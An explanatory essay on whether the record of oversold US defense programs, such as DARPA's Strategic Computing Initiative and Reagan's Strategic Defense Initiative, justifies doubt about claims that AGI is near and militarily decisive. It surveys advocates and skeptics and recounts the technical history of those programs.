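# Past defense technology hype as a reason to doubt AGI claims

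## What is being claimed about AGI, and why do skeptics answer with old defense programs?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one. Since about 2023, some technologists and American officials have argued that AGI is only a few years away and that the first country to have it will gain a very large military advantage. Many national security specialists doubt this. One reason they give is that the Pentagon has heard similar promises before, including about thinking machines and missile shields, and the results have often fallen short.

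How far that history counts against AGI depends on what exactly the advocates have promised, and they have not all promised the same thing.

### Definitions of AGI

An early definition of AGI included military use. It comes from a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, and appears in the briefing *AGI* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that now needs human intelligence. The definition in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, doesn't mention military use. It describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of five levels. The lowest, "Emerging", is about the standard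 of an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, and they placed the ChatGPT of the time there. The highest, "Superhuman", means outperforming every skilled human. Some people define AGI by money instead, for instance as an AI that earns $100 billion in profits. METR itself uses the term for AI that can automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

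An AI that does most desk jobs well could arrive years before a single system that beats everyone at everything. Being certain that no machine will ever beat everyone at everything doesn't settle whether one will do most desk jobs well.

### What the advocates have said

The boldest claim probably comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In one of them, *The Project*, he wrote that a lead of months in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be "potentially decisive in military conflict". He thought the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) quotes an even stronger phrase of Aschenbrenner's,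 "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". The military claims in *The Project* are mostly about superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner expects shortly after AGI, so they depend on both arriving.

Like the skeptics, Aschenbrenner argues from an old defense program, but his is the Manhattan Project. American officials were slow to believe in the atomic bomb, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding, which was only $6,000. By December 1941 the full-scale effort was under way.

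*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more cautious in form because it is a story with two endings set in 2030. In the passage that Lindsay quotes, defense officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether "a six-month AI lead is enough to render an opponent blind and defenseless". Nobody in the passage answers these questions, but the officials keep building anyway because they believe that otherwise they will lose catastrophically to China.

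The third claim came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress. On November 19, 2024, it published 32 recommendations. The top one, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as a system as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It gave no specific investment strategy, according to the Reuters report by Martina and Tong (2024), *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*. One commissioner told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance. Another, Michael Kuiken, told Axios, in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that everyone seemed to be headed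 toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

Each of these statements combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. A capability claim is that a system will be able to do a stated thing, such as intercept a warhead or do a researcher's job. An effect claim is that having the capability will change the course or outcome of wars, or the balance of power. Aschenbrenner makes a capability claim when he predicts that AI agents will start to automate software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and an effect claim when he predicts that an arsenal will become obsolete.

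Two weapons in Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) show the difference between doubting that a technology will work and doubting that it will change the outcome. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, a weapon that fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, and canceled it in 2021. The barrels wore out quickly, and ships could not supply enough power. People who doubted that the rail gun would work were right. Germany's Me-262, a jet fighter of the Second World War, did outperform ordinary aircraft. But it came late and was expensive, and in Lin's judgment the gains from Germany's "wonder weapons" did not make up for the resources they took from conventional arms. A skeptic in 1940 would have been wrong to say that the jet would never fly, but right to say that it would not save Germany.

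### The four programs

Four American episodes serve as the usual precedents.

- The Strategic Computing Initiative was the machine intelligence program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, from 1983 to 1993, planned at about $1 billion. The Pentagon came to see it as a failure, as Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) recount in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, and a long "AI winter" followed in which funders shied away from the field.
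- The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", was the program President Reagan launched in 1983 to defend the United States against ballistic missiles, with a largely automated system that included weapons in space. It stayed a research program and never became an operational one.
- The Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA) was the thesis, popular in the 1990s, that sensors, computers and precision weapons were transforming warfare, and network-centric warfare was the related doctrine that linking all forces in one information network multiplies their combat power. Pentagon officials had warned of a "military-technical revolution" in 1992, and in the essay *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* the complaint is that Washington has called for the same change ever since without delivering it.
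- The Third Offset Strategy was the Pentagon's effort, announced in 2014, to regain a military edge through autonomy and AI. Lin finds it less well defined than the two "offsets" before it, which relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and on precision weapons, stealth and sensors in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Who cites which program, and for what

Most writers who cite past defense programs are discussing military AI in general, and those who address AGI mostly use other arguments.

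Ciocca and colleagues use the Strategic Computing Initiative to reach a conclusion close to the reverse of skepticism. They call AI a transformative technology and say the growing sense of urgency about it is right. They worry about a hype cycle in which inflated promises meet the setbacks that any technology has, funders lose patience, and the United States squanders AI's potential while its rivals carry on. They treat the failure of the 1983 program as a warning about what disappointment does to a promising field. In 2021, Marc Losito and John Anderson gave the Pentagon a similar warning of an AI winter, according to The Next Web's *Military experts fear the Pentagon's been sucked into the AI hype machine* (2021). Neither warning is a reason to think the technology will not work, so skeptics who cite the Strategic Computing Initiative to cast doubt on AGI have to supply that argument themselves.

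Lindsay's earlier article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), uses SDI as its case. It draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an SDI advisory panel and published his technical objections in 1985. Parnas's central point was that nobody could write reliable software for a battle whose conditions nobody could know or rehearse in advance. Lindsay grants that Parnas was talking about an older kind of AI and that machine learning seems less brittle. He thinks the objection still holds, because the difficulty lies in war and in military organizations, and because commercial AI has developed in conditions that war lacks. Fully automated war, he jokes, is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". The capability he doubts is the automation of military decisions, and he mentions AGI only in passing, as one of other people's worries. So here too the writer does not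 himself extend the argument to AGI, at least not in that article.

*The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, written by Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung in early 2026, criticizes the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, a plan to push AI into warfighting and intelligence within months. It does not discuss AGI. Abou-Elias and Hartung compare the plan to the "electronic battlefield" of sensors and automated targeting in Vietnam. General William Westmoreland, then Army chief of staff, believed it might prove as revolutionary as the helicopter or the tank, but the Viet Cong found fairly simple countermeasures. They likewise describe networked warfare and precision strike in Iraq and Afghanistan as technological "miracles" that failed to achieve American strategic objectives. Their main objection is that these technologies did not bring strategic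 success, but they also question whether such weapons perform as claimed. They cite a General Accounting Office study of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that the air campaign had not borne out the claim by the Pentagon and its contractors that one laser-guided bomb would destroy one target. On average, each target destroyed took 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

Unlike the others, Lin explicitly declines to argue from past defense hype to doubts about AI. His list of oversold technologies includes missile defense, rail guns, hypersonic weapons and lasers, but not AI. He treats AI as a different kind of technology, one that organizes other equipment and so has fewer physical limits on how fast it can change. He points out that money, organizations and human understanding still limit software. But he thinks AI has to be judged case by case, which is hard to reconcile with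 dismissing it because the rail gun failed.

Horowitz and Kahn's *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), in *Foreign Affairs*, does address AGI. Horowitz and Kahn were two of the three people who had cited the Strategic Computing Initiative four years earlier, but here they draw on the history of electricity and the combustion engine instead of defense programs. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, and Alessandro Volta made a battery in 1799, yet most homes still had no power outlets when Nikola Tesla was developing alternating current in the late 1880s. Nikolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage was in production. They conclude that the AI contest with China is a marathon, that no country is likely to lock the others out, and that Washington should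 focus on adopting the AI it already has.

They doubt the capability claim as well, though less firmly. They think it unlikely that superintelligence is imminent, partly because researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as reaching it, and partly because the models of mid-2025 reasoned shallowly, had no long-term memory and tended to make things up. That description of the models is now out of date, but the historical argument has held up better. Electricity and engines did change the world, including war, so they can support the view that AGI's effects would come slowly and spread widely, but not the view that the effects would be small.

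### "Approximately zero"

Lindsay's 2025 essay is the plainest statement of disbelief. He puts the odds of AGI at "approximately zero", whether the year is 2027, 2030 or 2041, and concedes that few people share his view. Despite his work on SDI, he doesn't cite the missile shield or any other earlier weapons program.

Lindsay's main support for the number is philosophical. He thinks talk of AGI rests on misunderstandings about intelligence, organization, politics and war. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn", and says today's language models still cannot make meaningful commitments to a social world. He admits that he cannot do justice to any of these questions in a short piece.

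Lindsay also argues that AGI stories are inconsistent, using as his example Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde. In the book, AI is both a key determinant of world order and a destabilizing force, and leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, yet machines will kill with hardly any uncertainty. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lindsay argues, such stories can be used to justify anything. This is a fair criticism of the book, but it does little to support "approximately zero", because confused predictions about how AGI would affect world politics are not evidence about whether anyone can build it.

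His last objection is about motive, and it comes closest to the argument from defense programs. He says AI firms, defense contractors and acquisition offices all profit from hopes or fears about AGI, and he cites a McKinsey estimate that data centers will cost more than $5 trillion by 2030. As an earlier example, he gives the inflated threat of catastrophic cyberwar. He adds that the data on AI progress are contested.

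A salesman's motive is a reason to discount his claims, but it cannot bring the estimated probability of AGI down to zero, since people also have motives to sell things that work. A run of disappointing programs could not do so either, though it might move a forecaster from likely to unlikely. Only the philosophical claim could justify an estimate of zero, and Lindsay argues it least. It is not obvious that an AI has to care about anything to do a researcher's job or break into a network. Lindsay rules out a single system that exceeds people in all areas, but he accepts that AI will outperform humans at many specific tasks. His argument may therefore have little bearing on AGI as METR defines it, which is AI that automates most non-physical work.

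### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument from past defense programs to doubt about AGI. It can be put together from their pieces, and it comes out as two arguments. The version against the capability claim goes like this:

1. Since the early 1980s, promoters of American defense programs have said that new technologies would soon be able to do stated things, such as stop a missile attack.
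2. Many of those technologies came late, came in a reduced form or never came.
3. The claim that AGI is near resembles those promises in the respects that made them unreliable.
4. The fate of similar claims in the past is the right starting point for judging a new one.
5. So the claim that AGI is near deserves little confidence, unless there is strong evidence of another kind.

The version against the effect claim is different from the first line on:

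1. Some American programs did deliver much of the capability they promised, precision weapons and battlefield networks above all.
2. The United States still did not get the strategic results that their promoters forecast.
3. The obstacles were the enemy's countermeasures and the politics of the wars, and better technology would not have removed them.
4. AGI would meet the same obstacles.
5. So even if AGI arrives, the claim that it will decide wars or overturn the balance of power deserves doubt.

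For the capability version, Ciocca and colleagues and Lindsay's 2023 article provide material for the first two premises. Lin gives some support for premise 4 by listing the planning fallacy among the biases of defense buyers. This is the habit of ignoring what happened in similar efforts and focusing on what is different this time. The argument depends most on premise 3. Lindsay's remarks on motive support it, while Lin's separate treatment of AI counts against it. So does any other difference between AGI and a weapons program, such as who pays for it or how easily outsiders can check its progress.

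The effect version depends mainly on premise 4. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, comes closest to defending it directly. He says he is not equipped to judge whether AGI is coming and asks only what it would do. He argues that an enemy learns to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time, and that every innovation in Ukraine has prompted a counter-innovation. An advocate would reply that a superintelligence could design a response to a countermeasure before the enemy has built it. Radar and precision bombs could not do that, but whether it would be enough is an open question that past programs do not settle.

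The capability version of the argument relies on programs that did not work, such as SDI ("Star Wars"), while the effect version relies on programs that worked but still disappointed, such as precision strike. A skeptic who cites SDI and the Iraq war as examples of a single pattern is combining cases that support different conclusions.

This matters for policy because a person can accept one argument and reject the other. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, call the notion of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that brings decisive advantage by its mere existence "both dangerous and misguided". Yet they want the United States to pursue a national AGI program modeled on Apollo rather than wait and see. Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, took about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or roughly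 $100 billion in today's terms.

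## What became of the Pentagon's first programs for intelligent machines?

In October 1969 General Westmoreland told the Association of the United States Army that computers would soon help locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly. He thought "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". An early version, Igloo White, was already running in Laos, where the Air Force used it against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South.

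The historian Paul Edwards describes Operation Igloo White in *The Closed World* (1996). Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, some disguised as plants, to pick up engine noise, body heat and even the smell of urine. The signals went to a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where IBM computers showed a convoy as a "worm" of light moving across a map. The computers worked out the convoy's speed and direction, and the center radioed the coordinates to jets overhead. The computers could also release the bombs. The cycle usually took no more than five minutes, and the operation cost around $1 billion a year.

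In 1971 Senate staff pointed out that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in a year than the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Pilots found few wrecks. The North Vietnamese had learned to fool the sensors by playing recordings of truck engines and hanging up bags of urine, and the Americans bombed empty jungle. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, so a good deal of equipment had got through. The sensors detected signals and the computers aimed the bombs, but the system could not distinguish real trucks from decoys.

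### Japan and the 1983 plan

Fourteen years after Westmoreland's speech, DARPA proposed a new program to address much the same weakness. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), describes a radar that failed in a recent conflict. Four enemy aircraft approached as a group, then split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's computer tracked the middle of the group, jittered, and lost all of them. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could make it, and programmers back home took several days. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to this kind of surprise.

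The Pentagon got money for these programs largely because of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI, and Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that American politicians were already anxious about Japanese trade and technology. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, think many in Congress found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union.

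Two DARPA officials disagreed about what to promise. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to fund a broad base of research and see what uses came out of it. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for products. Congress in effect sided with Cooper by making the money depend on concrete objectives and milestones. So the October 1983 plan set dates for breakthroughs and included three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, and a battle management system for the Navy.

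DARPA planned the research in layers. Better chips would allow new kinds of computers with many processors working in parallel. Those computers would run AI software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning, and the applications would combine the software. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. But all the layers started at about the same time, so the people building the vehicle had to begin before anyone had built the computers and software it was supposed to use.

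### The land vehicle

DARPA imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, plan its own route, go around obstacles and report what it found. DARPA thought vision alone would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million. Clinton Kelly, who organized the application, asked vision researchers what dates were reasonable and then "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he settled for a schedule that they still considered too hard, though he thought it was too easy.

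The contractor, Martin Marietta, built an eight-wheeled white box, ten feet high, with a camera in front. In May 1985 it followed a paved road for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, the pace of a slow walk, and steered by sight for 870 of those meters. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open ground near Denver on a route chosen by its software, going around gullies and bushes, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. That November it averaged 14 km/h on a road, with a top speed of 20 km/h, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h. The vehicle met its yearly milestones but fell far short of what DARPA had described in 1983.

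Computer vision proved much harder than expected. Roland and Shiman record that the vision system behaved differently from day to day depending on the light. Low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac confused it, as did shadows, asphalt patches and tracked-in dirt. Each road-finding program had a flaw: one worked only on flat ground, a better one failed on curves, and one that could handle curves ran too slowly. At Carnegie Mellon University, which had its own test vehicle, the system sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, and the researchers marked the real road with masking tape.

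Public demonstrations added to the problems of DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle. A public failure would have embarrassed the agency, so Martin Marietta's engineers chose safe, off-the-shelf parts and had little time to try the researchers' riskier software. The Army had not asked for the vehicle and showed little interest in it. One officer complained that it was too easy a target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988.

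### The pilot's associate and the battle manager

The pilot's associate was to be a set of cooperating programs that would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats, revise the mission plan and talk with the pilot in a noisy cockpit. DARPA estimated that monitoring the basic flight systems alone could take several thousand rules, which computers would have to process perhaps a hundred times faster than existing ones could. In 1986 two teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell won contracts worth $22 million in all, and put up half the cost in the hope of winning a fighter contract later.

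Some parts of the Pilot's Associate worked. Texas Instruments produced a system that recognized 200 spoken words, and pilots tested it in F-16s. But the sponsors canceled the project before it reached its goal, which Roland and Shiman compare to R2-D2, the robot co-pilot in *Star Wars*. They blame the wider program's failures on a lack of connection between its parts. The Pilot's Associate probably depended on connection more than any other application, because its five expert systems had to share one picture of a fight in real time.

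The Navy got more from its program. It wanted a system aboard an aircraft carrier that would infer what the enemy intended, propose courses of action, simulate how each would turn out and write the orders. DARPA estimated that this would require 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions per second. The most useful result was a program at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii that tracked which ships were ready and helped to assign them. By 1987 it did in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely. A separate system aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* showed promise in exercises but could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers had no security clearances, so they built it with made-up data and had to guess what the real data looked like.

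Roland and Shiman credit the success ashore to the Navy, which set the requirements and tested each version with its own officers. The choice of task must have mattered too. Ship readiness is recorded, and someone already knows the rules for judging it. It is much harder to write down how an admiral guesses what the enemy intends, especially since the enemy tries to mislead him.

### Why more computing power did not fix it

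Most of this software consisted of expert systems. Engineers interviewed specialists and recorded their knowledge as facts and "if ... then" rules, which a reasoning engine applied to each case. Some of these systems did very well. The computer maker DEC estimated that it saved $40 million a year by using one to configure machines to customers' orders. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led the field, held that a program's success depended on the amount and quality of its expert knowledge.

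His principle also explains the limit on what these programs could do. A faster computer applies the rules faster but does not write new ones, so it still fails in situations nobody foresaw. Writing the rules was slow. MYCIN, a medical system of the early 1970s, took twenty person-years to reach 475 rules. At that pace, the Navy's 20,000 rules would have taken about 840 person-years, and a change in enemy tactics could have made some of them wrong.

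DARPA knew this and tried to get around it with a general-purpose "shell", a ready-made reasoning engine that anyone could load with the knowledge for a new job. In 1984 it hired two small California firms, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one. Neither produced a shell that could serve all the applications. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who ran Teknowledge's project and had reason to defend the method, wrote in 1993 that the expert systems of the time "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

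Another, older problem was that some early methods failed on larger tasks. In the 1960s researchers had written programs that moved colored blocks around a table, and they wrongly expected the same methods to move rail cars around a freight yard. In many planning problems, the number of combinations grows so quickly with size that a computer a thousand times faster can handle only a slightly bigger problem. In the early 1970s theorists gave strong reasons to think that no general method would get around this.

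By 1988 the Connection Machine, a DARPA-funded computer with 64,000 small processors, sustained 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations per second on large problems. That was roughly the bottom of the range DARPA had set for vision, although the machine was far too big for the vehicle. Vision still fell furthest short of its goals. Roland and Shiman found that it gained the least from the extra computing power because nobody had a method for turning the camera's data into a reliable picture of the scene. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, compared the effort to rowing to the moon, where more rowers don't help.

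Speech recognition was one part of 1980s AI that clearly improved with more computing power. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon's system handled a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95 percent accuracy, although it took ten times as long as the speaker did. But hand-written rules had nothing like the regular gains from added computing power that AGI forecasters now rely on, which is a large difference between the 1980s case and the current one.

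### Budget cuts and the AI winter

Some DARPA supporters and insiders think Strategic Computing achieved so little because its budget was cut. In December 1985 Congress passed a law that forced automatic spending cuts. Because President Reagan exempted missile defense, other military research lost more. DARPA had hoped to spend $142 million on the program in 1986, but only $104 million was effectively available.

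The cuts hurt, but they don't fully explain the failures. Funding for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million in 1986, while AI funding fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and rose again the next year. Yet parallel computers became the program's most visible success, while vision and the general expert system failed. AI seems to have been held back more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of money.

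Schwartz made the deep cuts to AI later, because he was disappointed with the results. DARPA's computing office cut its budget for AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million by 1989. These cuts were part of the AI winter. In *The Department of Defense's Looming AI Winter*, Losito and Anderson (2021) count two cycles of boom and bust in AI at the Pentagon, one from 1956 to 1973 and the other from 1983 to 1993. They partly blame the end of the first on the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military purpose. They argue that pressure for quick results after 1985 pushed basic research out of Strategic Computing, but Cooper's applications and the dated milestones had created that pressure from the start.

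DARPA never announced that Strategic Computing had failed. It drafted a plan for a second phase that moved "machine intelligence" under "software", but did not release the plan. According to Salisbury, no annual report or congressional testimony mentioned Strategic Computing after 1988. Funding continued until 1993 and totaled just over $1 billion, with a growing share going to fast general-purpose computers. Congress did not ask for an accounting, and the official record contains little assessment of the program.

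### What came of it later

DART, a planning tool that DARPA added late, is the best evidence against calling the program a failure. American logisticians used it around the 1991 Gulf War to schedule the movement of troops and cargo. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that it handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and loads at a time, and produced in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. They also report DARPA's statement that this one application more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. Roland and Shiman report a more modest claim, that DART justified what DARPA had spent on AI during Strategic Computing.

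The two versions differ by about twenty years of spending, and both appear to come from people with a stake in the answer. The value of a faster shipping plan in a war is hard to estimate. Still, nobody seems to dispute that DART worked and that the military used it. Like the Navy's readiness program, it did a narrow planning job on data the military already had. The claim for DART is also that it saved time and money, and nobody argues that it decided the war.

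Successes like this are easy to undercount because people in the field tended to stop calling a method AI once it worked. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, worked on software for running an aircraft carrier, and he answered "none" when a colleague asked how much AI was in it.

The land vehicle also led to later work. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes it as the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving after the laboratory robots of the 1960s and 1970s. DARPA started a new program for driverless military vehicles in 1992, this time with the Army's full support. Carnegie Mellon kept improving its own vehicles, and one of them, built on an Army truck, drove itself on a highway at up to 62 miles per hour. It used an approach that Strategic Computing had discounted, neural networks, which learn from examples instead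 of following hand-written rules.

In October 2005 Stanley, a car built at Stanford, won a DARPA race by driving 212 km through the Mojave Desert with nobody inside, at an average of about 31 km/h. The organizers had supplied the route as a list of coordinates, which made the task easier than finding a way across unknown country. Even so, the distance was four times what DARPA had imagined in 1983, and the race came twelve years after the end of the program that was meant to make such a drive possible. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in American cities, and people routinely talk to computers.

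In 1984 the computer scientist Severo Ornstein and his co-authors attributed the Strategic Computing plan to "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate", and they were right about its ten-year timetable. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had gone further and argued that AI was attempting the impossible. He was wrong at least about seeing a road and understanding speech, which later machines have managed to do. Strategic Computing is good evidence that experts with money and a schedule can be wrong about AI by a decade or more, but much weaker evidence that what they promised will never come. Herbert Simon, who had worked with Newell on the first AI programs, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

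## What did the Strategic Defense Initiative promise, and what did it deliver?

On March 23, 1983, seven months before DARPA published its plan for thinking machines, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He did not name a weapon or a date. In April 1984, the Pentagon set up an organization to run the work. The organization's job was to learn enough for the government to decide in the early 1990s whether to start developing a defense, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a history by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office.

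The United States had built a missile shield before SDI. In July 1962 the Army's Nike-Zeus interceptor passed close enough to a test warhead over the Pacific that the interceptor's nuclear charge would have destroyed the warhead. A later system, Safeguard, opened in North Dakota in October 1975 to protect missile silos. The Pentagon shut it four months later because it cost too much to run against new Soviet missiles that each carried several warheads. Safeguard's interceptors had to wait until the warheads were nearly overhead, when there were too many to stop. SDI's planners wanted to start shooting much earlier.

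### Layers and leaks

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. In the boost phase, the first few minutes, the rocket climbs on a bright plume with all its warheads and decoys aboard, so one hit can destroy as many as ten warheads. But the rocket is then on the far side of the world, and only weapons in space, or beams bounced off mirrors in space, can reach it in time. In the post-boost phase, the top stage releases the warheads one by one, along with the decoys. They then coast through space for some twenty minutes in the midcourse phase. The defense has the most time in this phase, but a light balloon in a vacuum flies exactly like a heavy warhead, so the defense must either tell them apart or shoot at everything. In the re-entry or terminal phase, the last minute or so, the air slows the balloons and exposes the warheads, and interceptors on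 the ground have a final chance to hit them.

Each layer of a missile defense lets some warheads through to the next. Suppose the Soviet Union fired 8,000 warheads, roughly the number its long-range missiles carried in the mid-1980s, at a defense with one layer for the boost and post-boost phases, one for midcourse and one for re-entry.

| Share each layer stops | Left after boost | Left after midcourse | Warheads that arrive |
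|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,200 | 1,280 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,600 | 320 | 64 |
| 90% | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 1 |

If each of three layers stopped 80 percent of the warheads that reached it, the defense would stop 99.2 percent of an 8,000-warhead attack. The remaining 64 warheads would be enough to hit each of the 50 largest U.S. cities.

The table favors the defense because it assumes the layers are independent. If the boost layer fails, the midcourse layer faces five times as many warheads as its designers planned for, and it may not stop 80 percent of them. The layers would also share sensors, communications and software. If there were a 5 percent chance that a shared fault disabled everything, that would add 400 warheads to the average number that get through, over six times as many as get through when the system works.

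Officials soon settled for less than a near-perfect shield. In 1987 they planned a first deployment, called Phase I, to disrupt a Soviet first strike and complicate Soviet planning. A defense that stops only some warheads can do this, because a general who does not know which warheads will get through cannot count on destroying the other side's missile silos and may decide not to try. But Phase I offered people living in cities much less protection than Reagan had promised.

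### How far short the lasers were

Many supporters hoped to destroy rockets in the boost phase with lasers or particle beams, which cross thousands of kilometers almost instantly. The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, appointed a group to find out how close such weapons were to working. Several of the group's members worked at weapons laboratories or for the military. In April 1987 the group reported in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis et al.) that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality.

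| Weapon | Best result by 1987 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times more power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times more power |
| Excimer laser (pulsed ultraviolet) | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 10,000 times more energy a pulse |
| Free-electron laser | Peak of about 1 megawatt at a useful wavelength | 100,000 to 1 million times more peak power, and physics that existed only in theory |
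| X-ray laser driven by a nuclear explosion | A working demonstration | Many physical concepts still unproven, so no figure |
| Neutral particle beam | Enough particle energy, at a hundredth of the current | About 100 times |

Chemical lasers came closest to the power a weapon would need, but they were not the most promising. Their long wavelengths require very large mirrors, and air absorbs the hydrogen fluoride beam, so that laser would have to sit in space. A ground-based laser needs a mirror that constantly changes shape to cancel atmospheric distortion. Experimenters had done this at low power with fewer than 100 actuators, the small devices that bend the mirror, but a weapon would need more than 10,000. Clouds would also block the beam, and Bloembergen and colleagues calculated that it would take five sites in separate weather zones to have a clear sky over at least one of them 99.7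 percent of the time.

The study group thought it would take at least ten years of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether beam weapons would work. They also warned that the Soviet Union might find it easier and cheaper to add decoys or attack the laser stations than the United States would find it to close the resulting gaps in its defense. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote a critique of the study, and Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) debated it in *Physics Today*, where both sides could at least argue about quantities that laboratories had measured.

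The later history supports the physicists' caution. Lin describes the Airborne Laser, a megawatt-class chemical laser that the Pentagon built into a converted Boeing 747 to shoot down missiles during boost. Iodine lasers like this one had become at least 200 times more powerful since 1987, but its power was still hundreds of times below the 1987 estimate for a laser that could help defend the whole country. It destroyed a missile in a 2010 test, and the Pentagon mothballed it in December 2011. Robert Gates, who was defense secretary until that summer, objected that a fleet of 747s would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, waiting for a launch.

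### Parnas on software nobody could test

The American Physical Society group did not address software. David Parnas had already done so in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), eight short essays he sent with his resignation from the SDI panel. Lindsay later applied Parnas's objections to modern AI. Parnas had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and was not a habitual critic of the Pentagon.

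His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. An engineer who drives a ten-ton truck over a bridge learns something about nine-ton trucks, because a small change in load makes a small change in strain. In a program, one changed input can lead down a path that nobody has tested, and a large program has too many paths to test them all.

Programmers get around this by releasing software, seeing what goes wrong in use, and fixing it. Parnas had heard of the Navy flying programmers to its ships by helicopter, and of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. By his account, nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions.

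A missile shield could not be tested realistically, because nobody could stage a rehearsal with thousands of Soviet missiles. The designers would not know what the decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. The designers also could not know which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive the start of the attack, so they could not work out the worst case the computers would face. The war would end before anyone could correct a fault. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He added that he could not build the system himself even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect twenty more years of research to change that.

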